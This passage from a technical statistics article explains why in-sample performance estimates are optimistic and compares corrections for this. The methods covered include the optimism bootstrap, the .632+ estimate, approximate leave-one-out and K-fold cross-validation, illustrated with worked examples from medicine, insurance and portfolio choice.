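expected optimism ≈ (1/n)(1 − μE(r − μ)³/σ⁴) = (1 − 0.7 × 2)/n = −0.4/n.

The investor's past record therefore understates the profit to expect on new bets. A very large payout raises the average return, but it raises the estimated variance by more, so the investor stakes less. As a result, samples with high returns tend to have small stakes. If the bet cost 0.5, the two effects would cancel, and at a higher price the gap would be positive. With symmetric returns, the gap would always be 1/n.

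### When the objective is linear

The formula works in that example, even though the profit is linear in the stake, because the rule for choosing the stake is smooth. It fails when the decision comes from minimising a linear objective. H then has no inverse, and a small change in the data can make the best decision jump from one corner of the allowed region to another.

Iyengar and colleagues suggest adding a small curved term to the objective and then subtracting it from the score. The term turns the jumps into steep but smooth changes. But their error bound holds only up to powers of log n, so it doesn't rule out a remaining bias as large as 1/n.

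Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, exploit the linearity instead. In their opening example, a manager can accept or reject each of 100 projects. Fourteen are worth +1 and the others −1, but the manager sees only three noisy measurements of each, with variance 2, and accepts every project with a positive average. The results, averaged over a million simulations, were:

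| Estimate of the total value of the accepted projects | Value |
|---|---|
| Apparent value | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.86 |
| Variance Gradient Correction | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

Leave-one-out is far off because it estimates the value of choosing with two measurements, while the actual choice uses three. Choosing with two would lose 1.87 on average. With so little data, dropping one measurement turns a profitable rule into a losing one.

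The Variance Gradient Correction uses all three measurements. Let Z_j be the average measurement of project j, with true value μ_j and a known standard deviation s. Let x_j be 1 if the manager accepts the project and 0 otherwise, and let V(Z) be the apparent value of the best choice.

1. The optimism is the sum of (Z_j − μ_j)x_j, the measurement errors of the accepted projects. When Z_j changes slightly, V changes at the rate x_j. (This is Danskin's theorem. The choice may change as well, but only when two choices are equally good, so this has no first-order effect on V.) Each term of the sum is therefore the rate at which V rises as we stretch the error in Z_j.
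2. We don't know the errors, so we can't stretch them. But adding fresh normal noise to Z_j has the same effect on its distribution. To raise the standard deviation by a small fraction ε, we add noise with variance (2ε + ε²)s².
3. We solve the problem again with the extra noise, average the change in V over many draws and divide by ε. Repeating this for every project and adding up the results gives an estimate of the optimism, which we subtract from the apparent value.

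We can check the example by hand. The expected apparent value of one project is μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Stretching the noise raises this value at the rate sφ(μ/s). With s² = 2/3 and μ = ±1, the rate is 0.154 for every project, or 15.39 for all 100, which equals 18.36 − 2.97. Each term has the same form as in Efron's formula for misclassification, since in both cases the noise matters only when it can push something across a threshold. As the number of measurements n grows, the gap for these projects would vanish exponentially fast, but the gap for a project worth exactly zero would shrink only like 1/√n.

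The method needs errors that are approximately normal with a known variance. A smaller ε reduces its bias but increases its variance. Gupta and colleagues show that the errors can average out over many decisions, even with little data on each, as long as a change in one estimate alters few of the other decisions. This condition is plausible for 100 separate projects, but less so if a tight budget links them all.

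### A score that is biased without any fitting

All the scores so far, except the calibration slope, are averages over observations, so their optimism comes only from fitting. If we apply a curved function to the average, fitting is no longer the only source.

Entropic risk is a measure that insurers use to give extra weight to large losses. For a random loss L and a degree of risk aversion α > 0, it is

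ρ = (1/α) log E[exp(αL)].

It is also the lowest premium that such an insurer would accept for covering L. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, point out that the plug-in estimate, which replaces the expectation with a sample average, is always too low on average, even without any fitting or selection. The logarithm bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithm is below the logarithm of the average.

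A second-order expansion of the logarithm gives the leading term of the shortfall:

Var(exp(αL)) / (2αn E[exp(αL)]²).

In their example, losses follow a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24, and so average 2.4. The formula gives these values:

| Risk aversion α | True premium | Leading term of the shortfall, n = 50 | Leading term, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
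| 1 | 2.74 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3.27 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The last row can't be right, because the plug-in premium is never below the average loss in the sample, so the expected shortfall is at most 3.27 − 2.4 = 0.87. The variance of exp(2L) is finite, but it comes almost entirely from losses of around 60, which no realistic sample contains. The leading term is therefore correct in the limit but doesn't approximate the shortfall at any practical sample size. Sadana and colleagues found in simulations that highly risk-averse insurers still underestimate the premium considerably with 500 observations.

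This bias arises on any finite sample, including the part that cross-validation holds out, so fresh data do not remove it. The root-mean-square error is also biased, but only slightly. With normal errors and n test cases, it is too low on average by a fraction of about 1/(4n), which is 0.25% for 100 cases.

If an insurer also chooses its contracts by minimising the plug-in risk, the fitting adds further optimism. Sadana and colleagues correct the validation scores by simulating from a distribution fitted to the losses. They fit a mixture of normal distributions, with special attention to the tail, because the sample itself has too few extreme losses to simulate from directly. In their insurance study, ordinary cross-validation led to contracts with a much higher risk on new data, while the corrected scores led the insurer to charge higher and more accurate premiums.

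## How can the gap be estimated and subtracted?

The formulas for the leading term require derivatives of the score and an influence function for the fit, and some procedures have neither. A more general way to estimate the gap is to refit the model, either to random resamples of the data or to the data with each observation left out in turn. For smooth models, a shortcut that needs only one fit gives almost the same result as the leave-one-out refits.

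### The optimism bootstrap

Efron introduced the bootstrap estimate of optimism in 1983. Medical researchers know the method as Harrell's correction, after a 1996 article by the biostatistician Frank Harrell and colleagues. We can't draw more samples from P, but we can draw them from P_n and treat P_n as the truth:

1. Fit the model to the n observations and record its apparent error.
2. Draw n observations from the sample at random, with replacement. This resample contains some observations several times and misses others.
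3. Refit the model to the resample.
4. Calculate the refitted model's average loss on the resample and on the original sample. The second minus the first is its optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the differences.
6. Add this average to the apparent error. (If higher scores are better, take the difference in step 4 the other way round and subtract the average.)

Efron considered 25 to 200 repetitions adequate. Step 3 must include every choice that depended on the outcomes. For example, if the analyst picked the best of several candidate models, refitting only that model treats it as if no others had been fitted, as *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) points out.

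Suppose observation i appears N_i times in a resample, and let ℓ_i be the refitted model's loss on it. The difference in step 4 is then (1/n) Σ (1 − N_i)ℓ_i. Since N_i averages 1, the average over resamples is

estimated optimism = −(1/n) Σ Cov(N_i, ℓ_i).

The estimate is positive when refitted models do better on the observations that appear more often in their resamples.

For smooth models, the bootstrap reproduces the leading term. The von Mises expansion holds for any well-behaved distribution, so we can apply it with P_n in place of P and the resample in place of the sample. The expected optimism of a refitted model is then tr(Ĥ⁻¹V̂)/n plus smaller terms, where Ĥ and V̂ are the sample versions of H and V and converge to them as n grows. Takano and colleagues give the derivation for a score that may differ from the fitting loss. The bootstrap therefore estimates the same trace as TIC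 without anyone having to work out derivatives.

For the sample mean under squared loss, the estimated gap, averaged over all possible resamples, is exactly 2/n times the apparent error. With 10 observations and σ² = 1, the apparent error averages 0.90, so the correction averages 0.18 and the corrected error averages 1.08. This is 0.02 below the expected true error of 1.10, a difference of order 1/n².

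### Nearest neighbours and random labels

The method fails badly for some models that are not smooth. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, demonstrate this with the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the closest training case. If the labels are coin tosses, unrelated to the inputs, every rule has a true error of 0.5, but this rule's apparent error is 0 because each training case is its own nearest neighbour.

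A refitted rule also makes no mistakes on its own resample, so on the original sample it can only mislabel cases that the resample missed. It mislabels half of those. The chance that a resample misses a given case is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.368. The refitted rule's error on the original sample is therefore about 0.368 × 0.5 = 0.184, and so is the corrected error. In a simulation with 20 cases, the corrected error averaged 0.180.

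More resamples or more data would not help. A new case from P almost never coincides with a training case, but 63% of the original cases also appear in the resample. This overlap does little harm when each observation only slightly affects the fit. Here, however large the sample, a single observation determines the prediction at its own location.

### The .632 estimate

To avoid the overlap, we can score each case using only models fitted to resamples that don't contain it. The average of these errors is called the leave-one-out bootstrap error, or out-of-bag error. It is about 0.5 for the random labels, as it should be. For models that do learn something, it tends to be too high, because each model is fitted to only about 63.2% of the distinct cases.

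Efron proposed a weighted average of this error and the apparent error, with weights from an argument about distance. Measure the distance from a new case to the training set by the probability content of the smallest neighbourhood that reaches a training case. With n training cases this distance averages about 1/n. With 0.632n distinct cases it averages about 1/(0.632n). The apparent error is the error at distance zero. If the error rises in a straight line with distance, the true error exceeds the apparent error by 0.632 times as much as the leave-one-out bootstrap does. Hence

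.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent error + 0.632 × leave-one-out bootstrap.

Efron thought the justification weak and recommended the estimate "with caution", but for smooth models the Taylor expansion leads to nearly the same weights. Let t = tr(H⁻¹V)/n. The apparent error averages t/2 below the best-in-class risk, and the true error averages t/2 above it. A model fitted to a resample has two equal sources of noise, because the sample differs from P and the resample differs from the sample. This doubles its extra loss, so the leave-one-out bootstrap averages t above the best-in-class risk. The true error is therefore two thirds of the way from the apparent error to the leave-one-out bootstrap. A weight of 0.632 instead of 0.667 leaves about 5% of the gap uncorrected. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (Park and Lee, 2026) derives limits for the Brier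 score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) that give the same 5% when the predictors are nearly useless.

For nearest neighbours with random labels, the .632 estimate is only 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.316, because the error jumps from 0 at a training case to 0.5 at any distance from it, rather than rising in a straight line.

### How .632+ repairs it

Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ estimate gives the leave-one-out bootstrap more weight when the model overfits heavily. It needs two more quantities.

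The no-information rate γ is the error the rule would have if outcomes and inputs were unrelated. To estimate it, we compare every prediction with every outcome in the sample. If a is the share of outcomes equal to 1 and b is the share of predictions equal to 1, the estimate is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

The relative overfitting rate measures how far the leave-one-out bootstrap has moved from the apparent error towards γ:

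R = (leave-one-out bootstrap − apparent error) / (γ − apparent error).

The weight on the leave-one-out bootstrap is then

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R),

and the apparent error gets the rest. Without overfitting R = 0 and w = 0.632. For the random labels R = 1 and w = 1, which gives 0.5.

This table shows results for nearest neighbours with 20 cases and two predictors. In the second design, one predictor carries some information. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the true error of the fitted rule.

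| Estimate | Random labels: average | Typical error | Informative predictor: average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.500 | – | 0.418 | – |
| Apparent error | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.420 |
| Optimism bootstrap | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.150 | 0.271 |
| .632 | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.268 | 0.162 |
| .632+ | 0.439 | 0.092 | 0.380 | 0.099 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap | 0.507 | 0.097 | 0.424 | 0.095 |
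| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.513 | 0.136 | 0.419 | 0.123 |

With random labels, .632+ averages 0.439 instead of 0.5 because the method caps the leave-one-out bootstrap at the estimated no-information rate, which averages only 0.475 with 20 cases. When the leave-one-out bootstrap falls below the cap, the apparent error of 0 gets some weight and pulls the estimate down further. The cap also removes the largest overestimates, so the typical error is still the smallest in that column.

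### Accuracy in small samples

The least biased estimate is not always the most accurate. In 1983, Efron compared the methods in five small designs. The first four used a straight-line boundary between two groups, and the last used logistic regression with stepwise selection from four predictors. The table gives the typical error of each method. Its last row adds the true average gap, which an analyst would not know.

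| Correction | 14 cases, 2 predictors | 20 cases, 2 predictors | 14 cases, 5 predictors | 20 cases, 5 predictors | 20 cases, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.208 | 0.158 | 0.136 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.167 |
| Optimism bootstrap | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.145 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| .632 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| True average gap | 0.114 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.094 |

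Leave-one-out cross-validation had little bias, but in two of the five designs it was so noisy that making no correction would have been better. The optimism bootstrap was much less variable but corrected too little. With 14 cases and five predictors, it added 0.103 on average, while the gap was 0.184. A second round of resampling raised the average correction to 0.184 but also added noise, so the typical error fell only from 0.145 to 0.138.

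The .632 estimate came close to the true average gap in every design. One reason is that its correction was almost uncorrelated with the actual optimism. The bootstrap correction, by contrast, had a correlation of −0.64 with the actual optimism in the first design, so it tended to be small in samples where the optimism was large.

In a much broader comparison in 1997, Efron and Tibshirani ran 24 experiments with linear and quadratic boundaries, nearest neighbours and classification trees, on simulated and real data with 14 to 100 cases. The typical error of .632+ was a median of 0.78 times that of leave-one-out cross-validation. Fifty resamples per data set were enough.

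Some of this advantage came from the cap, which especially helps when the labels are random, as they were in seven of the experiments. All 24 experiments also measured error by counting mistakes. That count jumps when a prediction flips, and much of the bootstrap's benefit comes from averaging over those jumps. For squared error with a smooth rule, Efron and Tibshirani expected little difference between the leave-one-out bootstrap and cross-validation. The results support using .632+ for error rates in small samples, but they provide little evidence about other scores or large data sets.

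### Leave-one-out without refitting

Exact leave-one-out cross-validation requires n refits. Stone's argument, described earlier for likelihoods, avoids them. Leaving out observation i moves the parameter by about minus its influence function divided by n, and averaging the resulting increases in loss gives

leave-one-out error ≈ apparent error + tr(Ĥ⁻¹V̂)/n,

with a remainder of order 1/n², as Commenges, Proust-Lima and colleagues showed in *A universal approximate cross-validation criterion and its asymptotic distribution* (2012). They also allow a score that differs from the fitting loss. The correction is then the sample version of the general formula for the gap.

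Calculating the score at the shifted parameter is often better in practice, and it also works for discontinuous scores. *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020) compares two ways of making the shift. The infinitesimal jackknife uses the same Ĥ for every observation, as above, so it inverts only one matrix. A Newton step instead recalculates the curvature without observation i. The two nearly agree under that paper's conditions. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and Liu, 2018) bounds the error of the infinitesimal jackknife in finite samples and shows that the method also works when a fixed number of observations are left out together.

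The difference between the Newton step and the infinitesimal jackknife matters for observations with high leverage. In least squares, the Newton step is exact and turns the residual e_i into e_i/(1 − m_ii), where m_ii is the leverage. The infinitesimal jackknife gives e_i(1 + m_ii). At either end of a straight line fitted to the inputs 1, 2, …, 10, the residual should grow by 53%, but the infinitesimal jackknife raises it by only 35%.

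Regression models don't need a separate matrix inversion for each Newton step, because removing one observation changes the curvature matrix in a simple way. *A scalable estimate of the extra-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out* (2018) uses this to derive a leverage correction for penalised regression. For unpenalised logistic regression, Park and Lee give the shifted log-odds as

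fitted log-odds + d_i(π̂_i − y_i) / (1 − π̂_i(1 − π̂_i)d_i),

where π̂_i is the fitted probability and d_i is the estimated variance of the fitted log-odds. Take a patient who died, although the model gave a risk of 10%, and let d_i = 0.1. The formula lowers the log-odds by 0.09 and the risk to 9.2%, which is roughly what the model would have predicted without that patient's data.

For the mean of 10 observations with σ² = 1, the expected values of the different estimates are:

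| Estimate | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Apparent error | 0.900 |
| Apparent error plus estimated trace | 1.080 |
| Optimism bootstrap | 1.080 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife, scored at the shifted mean | 1.089 |
| Exact leave-one-out | 1.111 |
| True error | 1.100 |

Exact leave-one-out is slightly too high because it estimates the error of a mean of nine observations instead of ten. K-fold cross-validation leaves out more data each time, and Iyengar and colleagues note that its bias stays of order 1/n when K is fixed. By the Taylor expansion, five-fold cross-validation overestimates the error in smooth models by about an eighth of the gap.

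### Correcting the scores of a heart-attack model

Takano and colleagues applied the optimism bootstrap to two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, the same two discussed in the section on the von Mises expansion. The data come from one region of GUSTO-I, an international trial of clot-dissolving drugs. One of their measures was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC compares pairs of patients, so it isn't an average over observations and the trace formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the bootstrap can be used without modification.

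| Measure | 8 predictors: apparent | Corrected | 17 predictors: apparent | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Brier score | 0.0504 | 0.0514 | 0.0493 | 0.0513 |
| Log loss | 0.1872 | 0.1919 | 0.1828 | 0.1918 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.901 |

The nine extra predictors seem to raise the AUC by 0.013, but after correction the improvement is only 0.002. Almost all of the apparent improvement in log loss also disappears. The larger model's predictions are more extreme than they should be, as its lower calibration slope shows. These figures give little reason to collect the nine extra measurements.

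### Which performance does an interval cover?

We can read the corrected score as an estimate of the true performance of this fitted model, or of the average performance over repeated samples and fits. The estimate is the same in practice, but its error is not. In the terms of the two-argument expansion, and leaving out everything of order 1/n,

corrected score − performance of this model ≈ scoring term

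corrected score − average performance ≈ fitting term + scoring term.

The first line has no fitting term because the corrected score and the target involve the same fitted model. For log loss after maximum likelihood, the fitting term is zero anyway, so the same interval can serve both purposes.

The calibration slope is an extreme case. For unpenalised logistic regression the apparent slope is 1 in every sample, so the fitting and scoring terms must cancel. The corrected slope therefore varies little from sample to sample and estimates the average slope precisely. The slope of the fitted model varies much more, and the corrected slope doesn't follow it.

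Takano and colleagues compare two methods for calculating intervals, both of which draw a second round of resamples from each resample. The two-stage bootstrap, which Noma and colleagues proposed in 2021, calculates a corrected score for each resample and uses the spread of these scores, which reflects the uncertainty about the average performance. The nested error bootstrap, which Takano and colleagues introduce, compares each corrected score with the refitted model's actual score on the original sample. The differences approximate the error of the corrected score for one fitted model.

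For the model with 17 predictors, the 95% intervals for the calibration slope are:

- **Nested error bootstrap:** 0.755 to 1.053
- **Two-stage bootstrap:** 0.877 to 0.924

The first interval includes 1, so the model may well be calibrated correctly. A reader who applied the second interval to this model would instead conclude that its predictions are certainly too extreme. The choice of interval matters much less for AUC, where the two intervals are 0.776 to 0.848 and 0.783 to 0.856.

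The nested error bootstrap drew 1,000 resamples and then 100 more from each, which required 100,000 inner refits. A faster version, the optimism error bootstrap, skips the second round of resampling by assuming that the correction would be the same in every resample. For the calibration slope, it takes the middle 95% of the refitted models' slopes on the original sample. This gives an interval of 0.763 to 1.053, almost the same as the nested method's.

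Takano and colleagues tested the intervals in 70 simulated scenarios with 1,000 data sets each. In the synthetic scenarios with 40 events (such as deaths) per predictor, 95% intervals contained the fitted model's true calibration slope or intercept this often:

| Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Nested error bootstrap | 93.3–95.5% |
| Optimism error bootstrap | 89.9–95.3% |
| Two-stage bootstrap | about 15–20% |

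The two-stage bootstrap's coverage generally fell as samples grew, because its intervals narrow faster than the fitted models' slopes converge. For AUC, Brier score and log loss, all methods performed similarly when events were plentiful. With few events per predictor, the nested error bootstrap was usually closest to 95%. With only one event per predictor, the methods failed to produce an interval in up to a fifth of data sets.

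Approximate leave-one-out can also provide an interval for log loss without resampling. The interval's width depends mainly on the standard deviation of the n leave-one-out losses, divided by √n. Park and Lee add a small term for the error that all the losses share because they come from the same fit. For ridge logistic regression, they prove that the interval has the right coverage in large samples if the number of coefficients grows more slowly than n^(2/3).

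### When there are many predictors

The theory behind the bootstrap intervals assumes a fixed number of predictors. Park and Lee also study unpenalised logistic regression when the number of predictors is a fixed fraction of n. A resample then has the same number of predictors but fewer distinct patients, so the refitted models overfit differently from the original, and the difference doesn't vanish as n grows.

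Suppose 1,000 patients have 50 useless predictors, and half of the patients have the outcome. Park and Lee's approximation gives an apparent AUC of about 0.626, although the true AUC is 0.5. The optimism bootstrap estimates this gap as 0.089 instead of 0.126, so the corrected AUC is 0.537. About 29% of the optimism remains, however many resamples we draw.

Park and Lee also calculated the remaining bias for informative predictors, in 38 settings where the number of predictors was between 2% and 20% of n. The corrected AUC was too high in all of them, by up to 0.101. The bias in the Brier score could be positive or negative, but was always less than 5% of the true score. An interval that only shifts the spread of the apparent scores by the estimated optimism narrows around the wrong value as n grows, so its coverage for AUC or the Brier score can fall to zero.

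## When does the gap shrink more slowly than 1/n?

When the number of parameters stays fixed, the gap's leading term is a constant divided by n. But many methods become more flexible as the data grow, so that each prediction depends on only a small part of the sample. Each outcome then keeps a strong influence on its own prediction even when the sample is large, and the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

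### Averaging the nearest neighbours

k-nearest-neighbour regression predicts the outcome at an input by averaging the outcomes of the k closest observations. At an observed input, the closest observation is the one already there, so each outcome has weight 1/k in its own prediction. By the covariance formula, the expected optimism at the observed inputs is

(2/n) Σ σ²/k = 2σ²/k.

The sample size matters only through the choice of k. The table shows the gap for 10,000 observations and σ² = 1. Its last column shows the gap divided by 0.014, the standard deviation of an average of 10,000 squared normal errors.

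| k | Weight of an outcome in its own prediction | Expected gap | Gap relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 141 |
| 100 (√n) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 (n/10) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

With k = 1, the apparent error is always zero. With k = √n, the gap and the noise both shrink like 1/√n, so the gap is 1.4 times the noise at every sample size. With k = n/10, the gap is 20/n, the same as for least squares with ten coefficients, but the predictions are crude. If four inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds a tenth of the data is 56% as wide as the full cube. Averaging over a region that wide blurs the true function, and more data does not reduce the blurring while k stays at n/10.

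For this method, there is an exact link between the apparent error and leave-one-out. An observation and its k nearest neighbours are together the k + 1 observations closest to its input. Kanagawa (2024), in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression*, uses this to show that

leave-one-out error with k neighbours = ((k + 1)/k)² × apparent error with k + 1 neighbours,

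provided that no two distances tie. If the true function is constant, the apparent error with k + 1 neighbours averages σ²k/(k + 1), and the formula turns this into σ²(1 + 1/k), the correct error at a new input. Leave-one-out therefore costs no more than a single fit.

### The general rate

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) extend the calculation to a wide class of methods in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* They split the error of a prediction into two parts. Its bias is the distance between the average prediction over repeated samples and the prediction that unlimited data would give. Its variability is the typical distance of one sample's prediction from that average. Suppose that bias shrinks like n^(−γ_b) and variability like n^(−γ_v), and let γ be the smaller exponent, which belongs to the slower part. Then, on average,

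- the plug-in estimate is too low by an amount of order n^(−2γ_v);
- K-fold cross-validation with a fixed number of folds is too high by an amount of order n^(−2γ);
- leave-one-out is too high by less than order 1/n.

In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, γ_v = 1/2 and the plug-in gap is of order 1/n. In k-nearest-neighbour regression, the variability is σ/√k, so n^(−2γ_v) is proportional to 1/k.

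The proof for the plug-in estimate resembles the von Mises argument, with a different centre for the expansion:

1. Let z_n(x) be the average prediction at x over repeated samples. This is a fixed function, so its average loss on the sample has no optimism. It already contains the bias of the predictions, which is why γ_b does not appear in the result.
2. Expand the loss of the fitted predictor around z_n, both on the sample and on new data. The quadratic terms cancel, up to smaller terms. On new data, the linear term averages to zero.
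3. On the sample, only the pairs of an observation with itself contribute to the linear term, as before. In a parametric model, an observation's influence on its own prediction, before the division by n, stays about constant as n grows. Here it grows like n^(1−2γ_v), because each observation has a large effect on predictions nearby. Dividing by n leaves n^(−2γ_v).

### Why K-fold cross-validation is too pessimistic

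Five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 cases estimates the average error of models fitted to 8,000. A model fitted to m cases has an expected loss of about C/m^(2γ) above its limit, for some constant C. The K-fold score is therefore too high by about

(C/n^(2γ)) × [(1 − 1/K)^(−2γ) − 1] ≈ 2γC/(K n^(2γ)).

If learning is slow, the last fifth of the data still improves the model noticeably. Leave-one-out has K = n, so the excess is negligible.

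A standard correction adds the apparent error of the full model to the K-fold score and subtracts the average loss of the fold models on the whole sample. For the mean of ten observations with σ² = 1, the five-fold score averages 1.125, the apparent error averages 0.900, and the fold models' loss on all ten observations averages 0.925. The corrected score averages 1.125 + 0.900 − 0.925 = 1.100, which equals the true error. Arlot and Lerasle (2012) study this version for density estimation and prove that, in large samples, using it to choose among nonparametric estimates works as well as possible.

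### When the confidence interval fails

The usual 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the score, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the n losses divided by √n. The interval has the right coverage in large samples only if the score's average error shrinks faster than 1/√n. The exponents 2γ_v and 2γ must therefore exceed 1/2, which puts the boundary at a rate of n^(−1/4). Iyengar and colleagues find three cases:

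| How fast the predictions converge | Plug-in | K-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and variability both faster than n^(−1/4) | correct | correct | correct |
| Only variability faster than n^(−1/4) | correct | too low | correct |
| Variability no faster than n^(−1/4) | too low | too low | correct |

Nearest neighbours with k = √n fall in the last row. The score is on average 1.4 standard errors below the true error. With normal errors, a 90% interval therefore covers the true error in only about 59% of samples, at any large n.

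Since γ is never larger than γ_v, K-fold's average error is never of smaller order than the plug-in estimate's, and its interval is never valid when the plug-in interval fails. Iyengar and colleagues recommend the plug-in estimate when variability shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), because it needs no refitting, and leave-one-out otherwise. They add that K-fold may still be preferable when underestimating the error would be dangerous.

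### The random-forest experiment

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Iyengar and colleagues simulated outcomes that depend linearly on ten inputs, with a noise variance of 1, and fitted forests of 50 trees. Each tree used about n^0.4 observations, which is 39 when n is 9,600. They approximated the true error with 10,000 new cases. In the table, a minus sign means the score was too low on average.

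| n | Plug-in: average error | Coverage | Five-fold: average error | Coverage | Leave-one-out: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | −260 | 77% | +370 | 66% | 72% |
| 4,800 | −150 | 86% | +320 | 47% | 85% |
| 9,600 | −110 | 85% | +280 | 42% | 90% |
| 19,200 | −70 | 86% | +230 | 34% | – |

The five-fold error shrinks more slowly than the interval, so coverage falls as the sample grows. Using twenty folds helped only a little, with coverage of 45% at n = 19,200. Nested cross-validation, a method of Bates and colleagues that allows for dependence between folds, did not solve the problem either. With five folds, its coverage fell from 81% at n = 10,000 to 47% at n = 300,000, while the plug-in interval's coverage stayed at 88%.

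The plug-in interval does well, but not quite as well as claimed. Iyengar and colleagues count any coverage between 85% and 95% as valid, but with 500 simulated datasets, 85% is about three standard errors below 90%.

The design also favours the plug-in estimate. At n = 9,600, each observation is in only 0.4% of the trees, so the forest can hardly fit individual outcomes, but its bias is very large. A correct model, left with only the noise, would have had an interval about 0.05 wide. The forest's interval was 730 wide, so nearly all of its error was misfit. Misfit hurts K-fold most, because K-fold removes data and so makes the misfit worse.

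A test on real data gave a similar but milder result. The test used n^(2/3) neighbours on puma32H, a public dataset of a million cases. As n rose from 10,000 to 40,000, plug-in coverage fell from 94% to 90%, and five-fold coverage fell from 91% to 81%.

### Rates are not constants

The plug-in estimate has the better rate only when bias shrinks more slowly than variability, which happens when a method smooths too much. In a well-tuned method, the two shrink at the same rate. If we know only that the true function has a bounded slope, the bias of nearest neighbours with d inputs can shrink as slowly as (k/n)^(1/d). The best k then grows like n^(2/(d+2)), which makes bias and variability both shrink like n^(−1/(d+2)). With two or more inputs, this rate is no faster than n^(−1/4), so the plug-in and K-fold intervals both fail.

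The plug-in estimate and the five-fold score then have errors of the same order but very different sizes. With four inputs and the best k, the squared bias is twice the variance σ²/k, so the expected loss is 3σ²/k above its limit. The plug-in estimate is too low by 2σ²/k. By the K-fold formula with γ = 1/6, the five-fold score is too high by 7.7% of 3σ²/k, or 0.23σ²/k, so the plug-in error is almost nine times as large.

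Iyengar and colleagues tested a case like this by choosing portfolios from the outcomes of about 30 nearest neighbours in a sample of 9,600. By their theorem, the plug-in and five-fold estimates both have average errors of order n^(−1/4), but the plug-in cost was too low by 1.11 and the five-fold cost was too high by only 0.03. The plug-in interval covered the true cost in none of the 500 datasets, the five-fold interval in 66% and the leave-one-out interval in 89%. In a simulated stock-ordering problem with n^(2/3) neighbours, five-fold had the smaller average error at all five sample sizes from 500 to 3,000, and its coverage was closer to 90% at four of them.

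Some of K-fold's pessimism is also avoidable. If each fold model uses the same fraction of its training data as neighbours, rather than the same number, the neighbourhoods stay the same size and the bias hardly changes. Only the variance rises, which makes the five-fold score too high by σ²/(4k), an eighth of the plug-in gap.

K-fold never has a better rate than the plug-in estimate, but this gives little reason to prefer the plug-in estimate in practice. For nearest neighbours, leave-one-out takes just as little computation and is much more accurate.

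### Which error, and for what purpose?

A K-fold interval that misses the full model's error may still cover the average risk of the fold models, or the expected value of that average. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), limit theorems for cross-validation are centred on these quantities. Iyengar and colleagues use such a theorem themselves, and it also holds at slow rates. Five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 cases trains each model on 8,000, so it has no pessimistic bias as an estimate of how well the method does with 8,000 cases.

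The width of the interval can also be wrong. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that nominal 95% intervals covered the target only 55% of the time on average, for three algorithms on 1,833 datasets. Those intervals use the spread of the K fold scores instead of the n losses, so the result doesn't test the theory above, but it does show that this common shortcut can be unreliable. Correlation between folds can also make intervals too narrow when cross-validation compares fitted models. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) proves a limit theorem whose variance includes this correlation and shows how to estimate it. This corrects the interval's width, but not the shift in its centre caused by the slow rate.

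Estimating a model's error is also a different task from choosing a model. Iyengar and colleagues clarified this in the published version of *Is Cross-validation the Gold Standard to Estimate Out-of-sample Model Performance?* (2024) by narrowing the title and the abstract's claim. In k-nearest neighbor regression, choosing k by the apparent error would always give k = 1, where that error is zero. Azadkia proves in *Optimal choice of k for k-nearest neighbor regression* (2019) that leave-one-out gives a nearly optimal k under fairly general conditions.

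### Unstable rules and rules that memorise

All these results assume that the expected loss is smooth and that leaving out one observation changes the prediction at a new input by a root-mean-square amount that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Leave-one-out can fail badly without these conditions, even though *Optimal cross-validation in density estimation with the L2-loss* (2008) proves that it is the best form of cross-validation for estimating risk in that setting.

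A rule that ignores the inputs and always predicts the more common label has a true error of 0.5 when the labels are fair coin tosses. With 100 tosses, its apparent error is too low by 0.04 on average, and this gap shrinks like 1/√n because the rule is choosing between two equally good predictions. Leave-one-out fails when exactly 50 labels are 1, because removing any case leaves the opposite label in the majority. It then gets every case wrong and gives an error estimate of 1. Such ties occur in 8% of samples, which raises the typical error of the leave-one-out estimate to 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the apparent error.

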